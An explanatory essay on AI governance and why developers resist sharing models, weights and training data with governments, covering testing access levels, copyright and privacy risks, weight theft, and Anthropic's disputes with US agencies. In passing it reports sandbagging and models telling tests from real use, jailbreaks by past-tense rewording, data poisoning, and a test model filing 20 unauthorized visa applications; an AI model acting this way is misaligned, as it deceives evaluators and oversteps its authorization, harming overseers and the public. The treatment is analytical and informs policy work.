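# Can AI governance rely on companies sharing models and training data with governments, and why do firms resist?

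## What could companies share, and why do governments want it?

AI governance is the laws, agreements and public bodies that governments use to try to limit the harm artificial intelligence may do. Much of it now concerns a handful of developers (the companies that train AI models), especially their frontier models, which are the most capable current general-purpose models. A model learns from training data, such as text, images and code, and stores what it learns as a very long list of numbers called weights. Anyone who has the weights can run, copy or alter the model. For the strongest models, usually only the developer has them. The developer is also the party that knows what the training data contained, how the model did in tests and what went wrong during development.

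Developers know things about their models that regulators need to know to judge the risks, a problem usually called information asymmetry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organizations, treats it as one of four main obstacles to managing AI risk. Developers know what data they used, what safety problems arose during development and how their models scored on internal tests, but much of this stays inside the company. Outsiders cannot easily build the same model to examine it, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Bengio and colleagues estimate that this cost has grown by a factor of about 3.5 each year since 2020, a rate that would take the largest training runs past $1 billion by 2027.

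Some of the facts that governments lack are unknown to companies too. Developers cannot always predict what a new model will do, and researchers often cannot trace why a given input led to a given output. A government that received all of a company's documents would therefore have as much evidence as the company, but still not enough.

When Britain set up its AI testing body, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gave two reasons for governments to test models that developers already test themselves. Developers' own safety research follows no common standard of quality or consistency, and only governments can test for dangers to national security, because such tests draw on very sensitive knowledge. If that is right, testing for these dangers requires both the developer's model and the government's knowledge of which answers would be dangerous.

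Three public bodies at the center of this work have quite different powers:

- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) belongs to the US Commerce Department and tests models by agreement with developers; by May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It cannot compel a developer to take part.
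- The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a research organization inside the British government that tests leading models before and after their release. It cannot compel anyone either, and the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) warns that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access to new models nor disclosure of incidents.
- The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can compel: since August 2, 2026 it has had the power to demand documents and access to models and to impose fines, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) sets out.

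### From a summary to the weights

A developer could share anything from a page of text to the model itself. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts most of these options into levels, separating what testers may do to a model from what the developer tells them about it. The order below runs only roughly from least to most revealing, since some developers would probably rather let a government query a model than search the training data.

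A summary of the training data might list the subjects and websites that the developer excluded, and the "dual-use" subjects (those with both beneficial and dangerous uses) that it kept. A government can learn from the summary whether the developer tried to keep a subject out of the training data, which it can't determine by questioning the finished model. More detailed summaries also give the proportions of different kinds of material and estimate how much dual-use material the filters missed.

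With access to the training data itself, a government can check whether it includes a particular item, such as a copyrighted book, a set of medical records, or the answers to a test on which the model did suspiciously well. A summary is too coarse for that, and the developer writes it. Bengio and colleagues accept that companies have legitimate reasons for keeping data private, but add that withholding it can also conceal the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material. Companies can open the data to inspection without handing over a copy. One option Charnock and colleagues include is "controlled querying", in which the evaluator searches the data under agreed limits.

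Internal test results can show governments how a model behaves and what the company knew about it when deciding to release it. The least a company could share is a yes-or-no statement. A more detailed disclosure would describe the method, the number of trials and the margin of error, and the fullest would include complete reports and transcripts of the sessions in which staff tried to make the model misbehave. The detail matters because a score alone can reveal very little about how hard staff tried.

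An incident report is a notice to a government that a model caused or nearly caused serious harm, or acted outside its permitted bounds. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, relays an example from the news site Axios. In October 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, told the US State Department that one of its testing models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form, one in May and 19 in August. The department had processed none of them. An application form does not by itself reveal that an AI model filled it in without authorization, so the department needed the developer to explain what had happened and whether it was still happening.

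Companies could also share information about models they use only internally. Bengio and colleagues point out that leading developers have systems more capable than any they offer to the public, so a government that studies only released products misses the most capable models. Only the developer can say how good the best current model is and what the company is using it for. CAISI gets some view of this, since its evaluations have included unreleased models.

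Besides sharing information about a model, companies can give governments access to the model itself. The most basic form is black-box access, which only lets testers send the model inputs and read its outputs. Most outside testers get no more than this, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Black-box access lets a government check the company's description of the model using questions the government chooses. If the testing happens before general release (pre-deployment testing), the results can still affect the decision to release. After release, anyone with an account can run similar tests, but the product's filters obscure what the model can do, and query limits can leave testers with too few results to support firm conclusions.

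Those filters are part of a model's safeguards, the training and filtering that make it refuse harmful requests. NIST states that developers frequently give CAISI models with safeguards "reduced or removed". Testing such a version shows what the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which rewording a harmful request, for instance into the past tense, was enough to get past a model's safeguards.

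White-box access lets testers inspect a model's weights and its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on its way to an answer. They can also train the model further to see what behavior emerges. Testers use these methods to find abilities or habits that their inputs didn't bring out. Charnock and colleagues cite studies in which such methods uncovered behavior that questioning alone had missed, though how far a government can get without them is still an open question. They also describe an intermediate level, grey-box access, in which testers may see how probable the model found each word it could have written. This helps with rare behavior because a tester can estimate the odds of a bad answer directly instead of asking ten thousand times and counting.

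Testers can have white-box access without the weights leaving the developer's servers, by working through a controlled interface or on the company's premises. Giving a government its own copy of the weights goes further, and the main benefit seems to be independence from the developer. On its own machines, the government can test the model on problems too secret to send to a company's servers, and it can run the identical model again two years later, when the developer has moved on to newer models. Any government can already do this with models whose developers have published the weights.

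The usefulness of all these forms of access also depends on how long testers have them. Broad access for four days may be less useful than limited access for a month. Charnock and colleagues argue that testers with one to three weeks can often find only the obvious weaknesses, because they have no chance to design new tests or repeat the ones that failed.

### Whom to tell, whether to require it, and who checks

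Arguments about "sharing with the government" often conflate several decisions, including whether to inform the government or the public. In the visa case, Anthropic told the State Department about its web form, while the company's public report the next day confirmed several incidents without naming the affected systems. A private channel makes sense for details that would help an attacker, but it leaves the public relying on the government's judgment with little means of assessing it. A US executive order of June 2026 set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that one official, the director of the National Security Agency, both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains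 hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had still not published the voluntary testing framework it finalized in August. Outsiders could not see the test results or the rules for testing.

Developers may volunteer the information or be compelled by law to share it. Anthropic went to the State Department on a Thursday. The next day, a White House task force declared that all AI companies were obliged to report such incidents. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, described this as the task force's first "action", prompted by the visa applications. But the statement included no penalty for companies that stay silent, so it is hard to say how much compulsion it added.

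Voluntary access can stop for reasons unrelated to the developer's willingness to share. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that in September 2026 the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until American officials had tested them. Within weeks the administration had reversed itself, according to a newspaper report carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Throughout, UK AISI had no legal claim on the models.

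Reporting a fact is also different from letting someone verify it. OpenAI once assured METR, an independent evaluator, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. The assurance was useful, but METR had to take it on trust. If OpenAI had supplied the full internal reports and transcripts, METR could have compared the results itself. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists the lack of legal powers to obtain models, the lack of independent verification, and the absence of mandatory incident reporting as separate gaps in British law.

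These decisions are independent of one another. A law can force a company to publish a statement that nobody can check, while a voluntary agreement can let government scientists run any tests they like in a classified setting and tell the public nothing. So mandatory disclosures aren't necessarily verified, and a government with no legal powers may know more about a given model than one with extensive rules.

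### An example: biological weapons

A government might want to know whether a new model helps people make biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because pre-release testing could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in making such weapons.

If a government has only a company's summary, officials may learn that the company tested its model and was worried enough by the results to act. They do not learn which questions the testers asked, how persistently they asked them, or whether the model's safeguards were on. Whether the safeguards were on can reverse the meaning of a good result. Charnock and colleagues mention cases in which developers reported only results obtained with safeguards in place, which makes a model look less dangerous than it would be in the hands of someone who had got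 around them.

With black-box access to the version that the company plans to release, the government's biologists can ask the model how to make a pathogen spread more easily. If it refuses, they learn that a member of the public who asks outright will get no answer, but not whether the model has the answer. The government should care about the difference because, if the model has the knowledge, public safety depends on the safeguards holding and on nobody stealing the weights. The biologists can try to trick the model into answering, but failing would be only weak evidence that it lacks the knowledge, because they can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs.

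Testing a model without safeguards shows more directly what it knows, because it answers questions it would otherwise refuse. Specialists can then grade the answers against their own knowledge, including things they may not discuss with the company. Good answers largely establish that the model has the ability. Poor answers are harder to interpret, because the model may lack the knowledge, the testers may have asked badly, or the model may have performed below its ability. Researchers have observed this last behavior in experiments and call it sandbagging, and Bengio and colleagues add that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from ordinary use.

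Details about training data can help testers interpret a model's poor score on a test of its knowledge about biological threats. Recent research cited by Bengio and colleagues shows that filtering the data can prevent a model from acquiring this knowledge. A developer could disclose which biology texts it filtered out and how much of that material got through anyway. If it removed the relevant papers and little got through, a poor score is believable because the model had hardly anything to learn from. If it removed nothing, the same score should make testers suspicious and lead them to try harder. Testers can also use the disclosure to choose their questions. For example, if a filter worked well on English text but may have missed diagrams or papers in other languages, they can put questions in those forms.

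A list of filtered texts alone, though, would be a poor basis for approving a model's release. The model may infer the missing information from related science that nobody thought to remove, and a model with a search tool can look up papers left out of its training data. The list is most useful to a government that can also test the model.

Even with all of this, officials would not know whether a person with little training could turn good answers into a working weapon in a real laboratory, given the mistakes beginners make. Bengio and colleagues caution that pre-release tests often fail to predict what happens in the world. Some evidence can come only after release, from what people try to do with the model, and the developer is usually the first to see that too.

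## Why do developers keep training data secret?

A developer that told a government which biology texts it had filtered out of its training data would be more open than most. The best measure of what developers publish is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a yearly scoring exercise by university researchers ("foundation model" means a general-purpose model). The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about which facts they had made public. Seven companies filled in their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public documents. Two researchers independently scored every answer, and the companies could then dispute the scores.

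The companies averaged 31 percent on how they acquire their data and 15 percent on what the data consists of, which includes its size, its mix of languages and subjects, and whether outsiders can examine or reproduce it. Eight of the 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, scored zero in the second category. IBM got full marks in both, and without it the averages fall to 25 and 8 percent.

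The average score over all 100 questions rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. But Wan and colleagues kept only nine questions unchanged from the previous edition, made several others stricter and added new companies, so it is impossible to tell how much of the fall reflects a change in companies' behavior. The number of companies that agreed to submit reports is a better sign of the trend. It fell from 14 in 2024 to seven in 2025, although the researchers asked more of them in 2025. Training data was among the most opaque subjects in all three editions.

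Companies that let anyone download their models' weights disclose little more about their training data than companies that don't. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), none of sixteen notable open releases included the description of training data required by the standard definition of open-source AI. Fuller disclosure is possible, since a public consortium in Switzerland released a model together with its data and training code.

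All of this concerns public disclosure. A company could score zero on the index and still tell a regulator a great deal, and some of its reasons for not publishing would not apply to confidential disclosure.

### Competition

Data largely determines what a model can do, and developers will pay for good data. Thirteen authors sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books. One Meta employee had called books the "best resources we can think of", and the company's head of generative AI had discussed spending up to $100 million on licenses, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025). Books are usually well written, and they keep to one style and structure for hundreds of pages, which helps a model learn to handle long texts.

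Preparing the data can cost as much as finding it. IBM told Wan and colleagues that one of its small models cost $10 million, including $4 million for data processing. IBM's share doesn't hold for every company, since Writer, which sells AI to businesses, reported a similar budget with nothing set aside for data. Still, a rival that learned which filters worked would avoid a lot of trial and error.

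*AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026) explains that developers rely on trade secrecy because patents and copyright protect their work poorly. A patent requires an invention specific enough to define in an application, and a new algorithm may be too abstract to qualify. Copyright requires a human author, but a mathematical process produces a model's weights. Most progress in AI comes from better choice of data, more computing power and accumulated know-how, which fit neither category. Unlike a drug company, which can publish the formula of a patented drug and still stop imitators for years, a developer that publishes its filtering method loses its protection, because a trade secret lasts only while it is kept secret.

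OpenAI described the composition of GPT-3's training data but published nothing comparable for its successor, GPT-4. Open Future's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2024) attributes the industry-wide change to growing competition. That explanation is plausible and seems to fit the timing, but the commercial value of these models and the risk of lawsuits over them grew together, so we can't determine from the timing alone which of the two made companies disclose less.

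### Copyright

A developer that names its sources tells rights holders whom to sue and gives them evidence. Apple, for example, disclosed that it had used a dataset called RedPajama. Until April 2024, the website that hosted RedPajama stated that the dataset included Books3, a collection of pirated books. Two authors, Grady Hendrix and Jennifer Roberson, connected the two statements and sued Apple in September 2025, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Apple Hit With Copyright Class Action Over Pirated Books Dataset* (2025).

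Hendrix and Roberson's *Class Action Complaint* (2025) alleges that Apple trained its OpenELM models on Books3, but only that it "likely" trained its Foundation Language Models on the same dataset. The difference suggests how silence about training data can help a defendant. According to Top Class Actions, Hendrix and Roberson also accuse Apple of having "concealed" its sources to avoid legal scrutiny. These are allegations, but another company's lawyers could easily conclude that Apple got little credit for what it did disclose.

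The sums at stake are large. In July 2026 a judge approved a settlement under which Anthropic will pay $1.5 billion for having downloaded books from two pirate libraries. That is about $3,000 a book, before costs and fees, for 482,460 books, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). Only books on an agreed list count, so the list in effect determined the bill. According to the notice to authors, a court could award anything from $200 to $150,000 per work. At the top rate, the listed books would have come to about $72 billion. Several people have since appealed the settlement, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026).

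Anthropic's legal trouble came from how it got the books. Before the settlement, Judge William Alsup ruled that AI companies may train on books they bought legally but not on pirated ones, according to JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026). His ruling, issued on June 23, 2025, relied on fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer in the Meta case. Levi, Chiruvolu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fair Use and AI Training* that both judges found training a model to be a "highly transformative" use of books, which counts in a developer's favor.

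The two judges disagreed about the harm to authors. Alsup likened training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write, which may also produce competing books. Chhabria rejected the comparison because one person with a model can produce countless competing works very quickly. He thought that training on copyrighted work without permission would be illegal in most cases, and that Meta won only because these 13 authors had brought no evidence of such harm. Publishing a list of sources is therefore legally risky under Alsup's reasoning if the list includes pirated copies, and may be risky under Chhabria's even if the developer bought every book.

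In September 2026 the Third Circuit issued what was, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*, the first American appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. Contractors for the defendant, ROSS Intelligence, had written about 25,000 memos to train its legal search engine, using thousands of the short summaries of legal points in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database. Circuit Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, held for the court that this was not fair use, because ROSS had copied the summaries for a very similar purpose and meant to compete directly with Westlaw. The ruling does not settle the question for models that write new text, since ROSS's tool only retrieved passages from existing court opinions, but it gives developers whose products compete with their sources another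 reason for caution.

Secrecy does not fully protect a developer from liability, because a court can order the company to hand over its records once a lawsuit is under way. The Anthropic settlement followed extensive disclosure of this kind. But authors who cannot tell whether a company used their books may never sue.

### Ingredients and recipes

Critics think companies cite competition to hide their real reason, which is fear of lawsuits. The Copyright Alliance, which lobbies for rights holders, calls trade-secret worries a "smoke screen" in *Requiring AI Transparency Won't Destroy the Trade Secrets of AI Companies*. It argues that text anyone can download is not secret, that many developers use the same sources, and that most see their advantage in their algorithms. It wants developers to name the copyrighted works they used without a license, not to reveal weights or methods.

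Open Future, which campaigns for access to data, makes a similar case about the public summary of training data that EU law requires. European law treats information as a trade secret only if it is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and has an owner who takes reasonable steps to keep it so. The name of a public dataset isn't secret, so it fails the first condition. A summary also doesn't let anyone reconstruct the data. It lists ingredients without revealing how much of each source the developer used, what it filtered out and how, or in what order the model saw the rest. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body, had objected that publishing the "exact content" of training data would expose very sensitive information, but Open Future replies that nobody had asked for that.

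For the names of the big sources, I think — no developer could object much.

In the Meta case, the US District Court for the Northern District of California recorded that about two-thirds of the data for Meta's first two Llama models came from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and most of the rest from equally familiar sources such as Wikipedia. A competitor could have guessed where nearly all of it came from. When xAI challenged California's training-data law, a federal court found no sign that the high-level description the law requires threatened any trade secret.

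The comparison with cooking has limits, though. Meta's staff were looking for more books, and a rival would have liked to know where they found them. A list that gives quantities is also closer to a recipe. If a developer doubled the share of mathematics in its data and its next model reasoned much better, competitors would want to know about the change.

Developers hide some facts that hardly anyone could sue over, such as a dataset's size and its mix of languages, and these cases help separate competition from liability as explanations. Only five of the 13 companies that Wan and colleagues scored had published the size of their datasets. Licensed data is a better test, because the developer has paid for it. Only IBM named its licensed sources, although the press has reported many licensing deals. Liability could still play some part, since a list of the publishers a company has paid would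 reveal which ones it hasn't, and some contracts may forbid disclosure. But competition looks like the simpler explanation for secrecy about quantities, methods and purchases, while liability better explains why companies won't name public sources that their rivals already use.

Developers can resist both pressures. IBM works under the same copyright law as everyone else, yet it answered every question about its data. Wan and colleagues conclude that the companies' own choices matter a great deal. IBM and the two runners-up, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, whose lawyers may want to know where a model's data came from. None of the three has the most capable model, so they probably also have less to lose by disclosing their data.

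### Personal data

Text scraped from the web contains many names, addresses and things people wrote without expecting a company to train on them. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, people can ask a company what personal data it holds about them and can demand its erasure. They are unlikely to ask unless they have reason to think a developer has their data, which is why Open Future wants developers to name their sources. Developers have a reason not to, because many requests could be expensive to handle. Deleting a record from a dataset is fairly easy, but removing what a finished model has learned from it is much harder.

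It is hard to judge how much privacy law contributes to companies' silence about their training data. The argument that it does rests mostly on their having an incentive to stay silent, whereas for copyright there are lawsuits that began with a disclosure.

Privacy is a much better reason for withholding the data than for withholding the list of sources. Publishing a scraped dataset would spread the personal details in it again, and even the Copyright Alliance does not ask for disclosures that would conflict with privacy law. Naming the websites a developer scraped usually doesn't reveal anyone's personal details.

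### Attackers

Developers also have security reasons to keep training data secret. Musser describes two kinds of attack that bear on this data. The first, membership inference, tests whether a particular document was in it. A model tends to predict text it was trained on better than similar text it wasn't trained on, so an attacker can feed it the document and measure how well it predicts the text. Authors with a fair grievance may use this method to check whether a model was trained on their novels. But if the document is a patient's record from a clinic that treats a single disease, a positive result reveals the diagnosis. The result is a statistical guess, and someone who knows the sources of the training data can guess more accurately because they know which documents to test and what to compare them with.

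The second is data poisoning, in which an attacker plants a small number of doctored texts where a developer is likely to collect them, hoping that the next model will learn some bad behavior from them. Musser notes that even general information about how a company collects data can help an attacker. If attackers know which sites a developer uses and how it filters data, they can choose where to plant the texts and write them to pass the filters.

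These are real risks, but they justify less secrecy than companies practice. Anyone planning to poison a model can already assume that developers collect Wikipedia and Common Crawl. Filter details deserve more protection, as do the names of small or obscure sources that an attacker could more easily tamter with. A company can withhold this information and publish the rest.

### Not knowing what is there

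Some developers may be unable to account fully for their data because they did not assemble all of it. A company that downloads the RedPajama dataset gets whatever its compilers included. ROSS got its training memos from a contractor, which had used a subcontractor. Tracing every text to its origin would require working back through each of these steps.

Finding out who owns each text is even harder. In the Anthropic settlement, the administrator combined records from more than 170 publishers, the US Copyright Office, authors' groups and booksellers to find the owners of fewer than half a million books. It expected to spend about $15 million on finding the owners, notifying them and processing their claims. Most web pages lack the registration numbers that books have, and a large training set may include billions of pages. When Meta tried to license books for AI training, it found that the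 rights generally belonged to individual authors rather than publishers.

So a complete inventory could be very expensive, but a list of the main sources should not be, since a developer knows where it sent its crawlers (the programs that collect web pages) and whom it paid. Wan and colleagues asked only for the five largest sources of each kind, and they gave credit to companies that said they lacked a fact and named whoever had it. Ten of the 13 companies still scored no more than a third of the points for data acquisition, and ignorance can explain little of that shortfall.

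### Telling a regulator in confidence

If a government asks for the same information and promises not to publish it, the security objection nearly disappears, because an attacker learns nothing unless the file leaks. Most of the competitive objection disappears too, because a trade secret can survive disclosure to an official who must keep it confidential. The company still has to worry about what else the government might do with the information. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, a 1984 case that Musser discusses, the Supreme Court considered data that a pesticide maker had given the Environmental Protection Agency under a promise of secrecy. The Court held that the agency could not use the data to approve competitors' products without compensating the company.

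A confidential filing would be less likely than a public list to start a copyright lawsuit, because authors would not see it. But to make the filing, the company has to write down what it used, and a court may order it to produce that document in a later case. A developer that has never drawn up such a list may prefer not to, whoever asks for it.

Confidentiality may not help at all when developers are worried about privacy law, because they fear regulators as much as the public. An AI safety agency that received a list of data sources could pass it to a data protection authority, which could then open an investigation. If lawmakers barred the agency from sharing the list, developers would probably disclose more, but the agency would then be withholding evidence that the data protection authority needs to enforce the law.

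Tracing the data for a regulator costs as much as tracing it for the public, and may cost more, because a regulator can ask for details that no public summary would include.

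## What does a developer risk by giving a government its model?

A government that has a model, rather than just a description of it, can use it for its own purposes or let it leak or be stolen. It may also decide, after examining the model, that the company should not be selling it. Some of these outcomes would hurt the public as well as the developer.

### Theft

Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice a theft. The developer loses an advantage it spent heavily to gain. The thief can also train the model to stop refusing harmful requests and run it on private machines, where the developer's safeguards and monitoring no longer protect the public.

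In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, identified 38 distinct methods of attack that could be used to steal a model's weights. They also described five levels of security, from a first that would stop amateurs to a fifth that should withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. They advise developers to keep the weights on as few systems as possible and to give as few people as possible access to them. Putting a second copy on government machines would increase the number of both.

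Giving the government a copy of the model's weights adds to the risk of theft, even if the government guards its copy better than the developer guards the original. Suppose, using invented figures, that thieves have a 10 percent chance of stealing the developer's copy in a given year and an independent 5 percent chance of stealing the government's. The chance that at least one copy is stolen is then 1 − (0.90 × 0.95), or 14.5 percent. Sharing could still lower the overall risk if the government helped the developer protect its own copy in return.

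Governments do lose valuable secrets. In December 2020 the US Commerce Department, where CAISI now sits, confirmed that hackers had broken into one of its bureaus. A closer parallel to a stolen model is a hacking tool for Windows computers that a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published in April 2017. A month later the WannaCry attack used it to lock computers around the world, including some in British hospitals. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote that the attackers' code came from exploits stolen from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence service. A frontier model may be somewhat harder to steal, since its weights are an enormous file and someone may notice the transfer.

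A government with only black-box access has no copy of the model for anyone to steal, but its test findings can still leak. A short report on how to get past the model's safeguards would help an attacker for as long as the method worked.

### Spying and hacking

A government could also use a model it receives for testing to spy on people or break into computers. Testers most want a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, which would also be the most useful version for a hacking unit.

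Once a model runs on government systems, its developer has very little control over how officials use it. American defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and the Defense Department has had its own version, Claude Gov, since March 2025. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that by January 2026 the terms of use permitted offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing those two limits and could not directly see what the department did with the model. Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the scoring system cannot block anything.

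The government had bought these models and Anthropic had agreed to the offensive uses, so this was different from testers passing a borrowed model to spies. There seems to be no public evidence of that happening. But a developer that let a government put a test copy on classified machines would be just as unable to see how it was used, and would learn of a broken promise only if somebody leaked it.

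Testing a model can also mean using it. One way to test whether a model can find software flaws is to have it look for some, and the flaws it finds are real. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model identified thousands of vulnerabilities, and that the US government was among the roughly 200 organizations with access to it. An agency that learns of a flaw can tell the software's maker, or it can keep the flaw secret and exploit it against an adversary. If it keeps the flaw secret, everyone who runs the software stays exposed, as Windows users were before WannaCry.

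Much of this use is lawful, and some of it is what citizens expect of their armed forces. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions. But a developer can fairly complain when a government uses access granted for testing to get a model without the conditions the company would have required in a sale.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

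Anthropic tried to keep its conditions and was seriously harmed as a result. In fall 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, told the company to accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. It thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for the mass surveillance AI makes possible.

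On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree to supply its model without restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department and its contractors, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then designated the company a supply-chain risk under two different laws and barred military contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

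Because there were two laws, Anthropic sued in two courts, and the courts disagreed. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin, of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair procedure beforehand. The government's only written justification was a four-page memorandum, which officials produced after two of the three measures it was supposed to justify. The memorandum relied on the claim that Anthropic could still access its models after delivery, but the government later backed away from that claim. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust the company, partly because of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

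The federal appeals court in Washington reviewed the other designation and in April declined to suspend it while the case went on, in an order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" (quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*) against interfering with military procurement during a war. On September 25 the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Katsas took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models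 shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, Defense News reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web.

Lin has the stronger argument about motive. Days before the designation, Hegseth had been considering a law for companies that are essential to national security, and afterwards his department kept negotiating with Anthropic and told it "we are very close here". Officials who truly feared sabotage would be unlikely to do either. Katsas's worry doesn't depend on motive, however. A model trained to refuse some requests might refuse at a critical moment, and a military may reasonably decline to buy it. Lin agreed that the department could choose its own suppliers, but Katsas's worry doesn't explain why a contractor should be unable to use Claude for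 its payroll.

The dispute began with contract terms and public criticism, not with anything Anthropic had disclosed under a testing agreement. It bears on sharing because the government that asks developers to volunteer their models is also a large customer, and it used its power as a customer, along with much broader powers, against a company that argued with it. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business. During the negotiations, Amodei had also emailed the department in some detail about how Claude behaves and fails. There is no sign that officials used those emails against the company, but another developer's lawyers might well advise giving less detail.

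Anthropic's October 2026 securities filing warned investors that government bodies might "disproportionately or selectively" target it with investigations, licensing restrictions or visa actions against its staff, as quoted by Rahman (2026) in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be 'Targeted' Under Trump*. Such filings are weak evidence, because companies list as many risks as they can to avoid later lawsuits. The filing also attributed the risk to Anthropic's policy work and public statements, not to information it had shared. But licensing restrictions, at least, had already occurred by October.

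### The order that took Fable 5 offline

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two models built on the same weights. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organizations for defensive cybersecurity. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It couldn't check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

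The trigger was a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model the company tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* also judged that the capabilities in Amazon's report were not new, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated.

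Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell one company privately that it needs a license for a particular export. The department had used such letters fairly regularly for computer chips bound for China, according to Just Security. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls Lutnick's letter the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

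Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal basis for the order doubtful. The regulation that Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence users from certain countries, such as China and Russia, yet the order covered all foreign nationals. A more basic problem is that someone who only reads a model's answers may not have received an export at all. The user never sees the weights, and the Commerce Department had long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department would probably reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by training on enough of its answers. The essay argues that this reply would probably fail, because the same rules exempt finished software, even though a patient engineer can recover secrets from that too.

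The essay accepts that giving someone the weights probably counts as an export. American law would therefore apply more clearly to a developer that sent a copy of its weights to a foreign testing body, such as UK AISI, than to one that gave the same testers an account.

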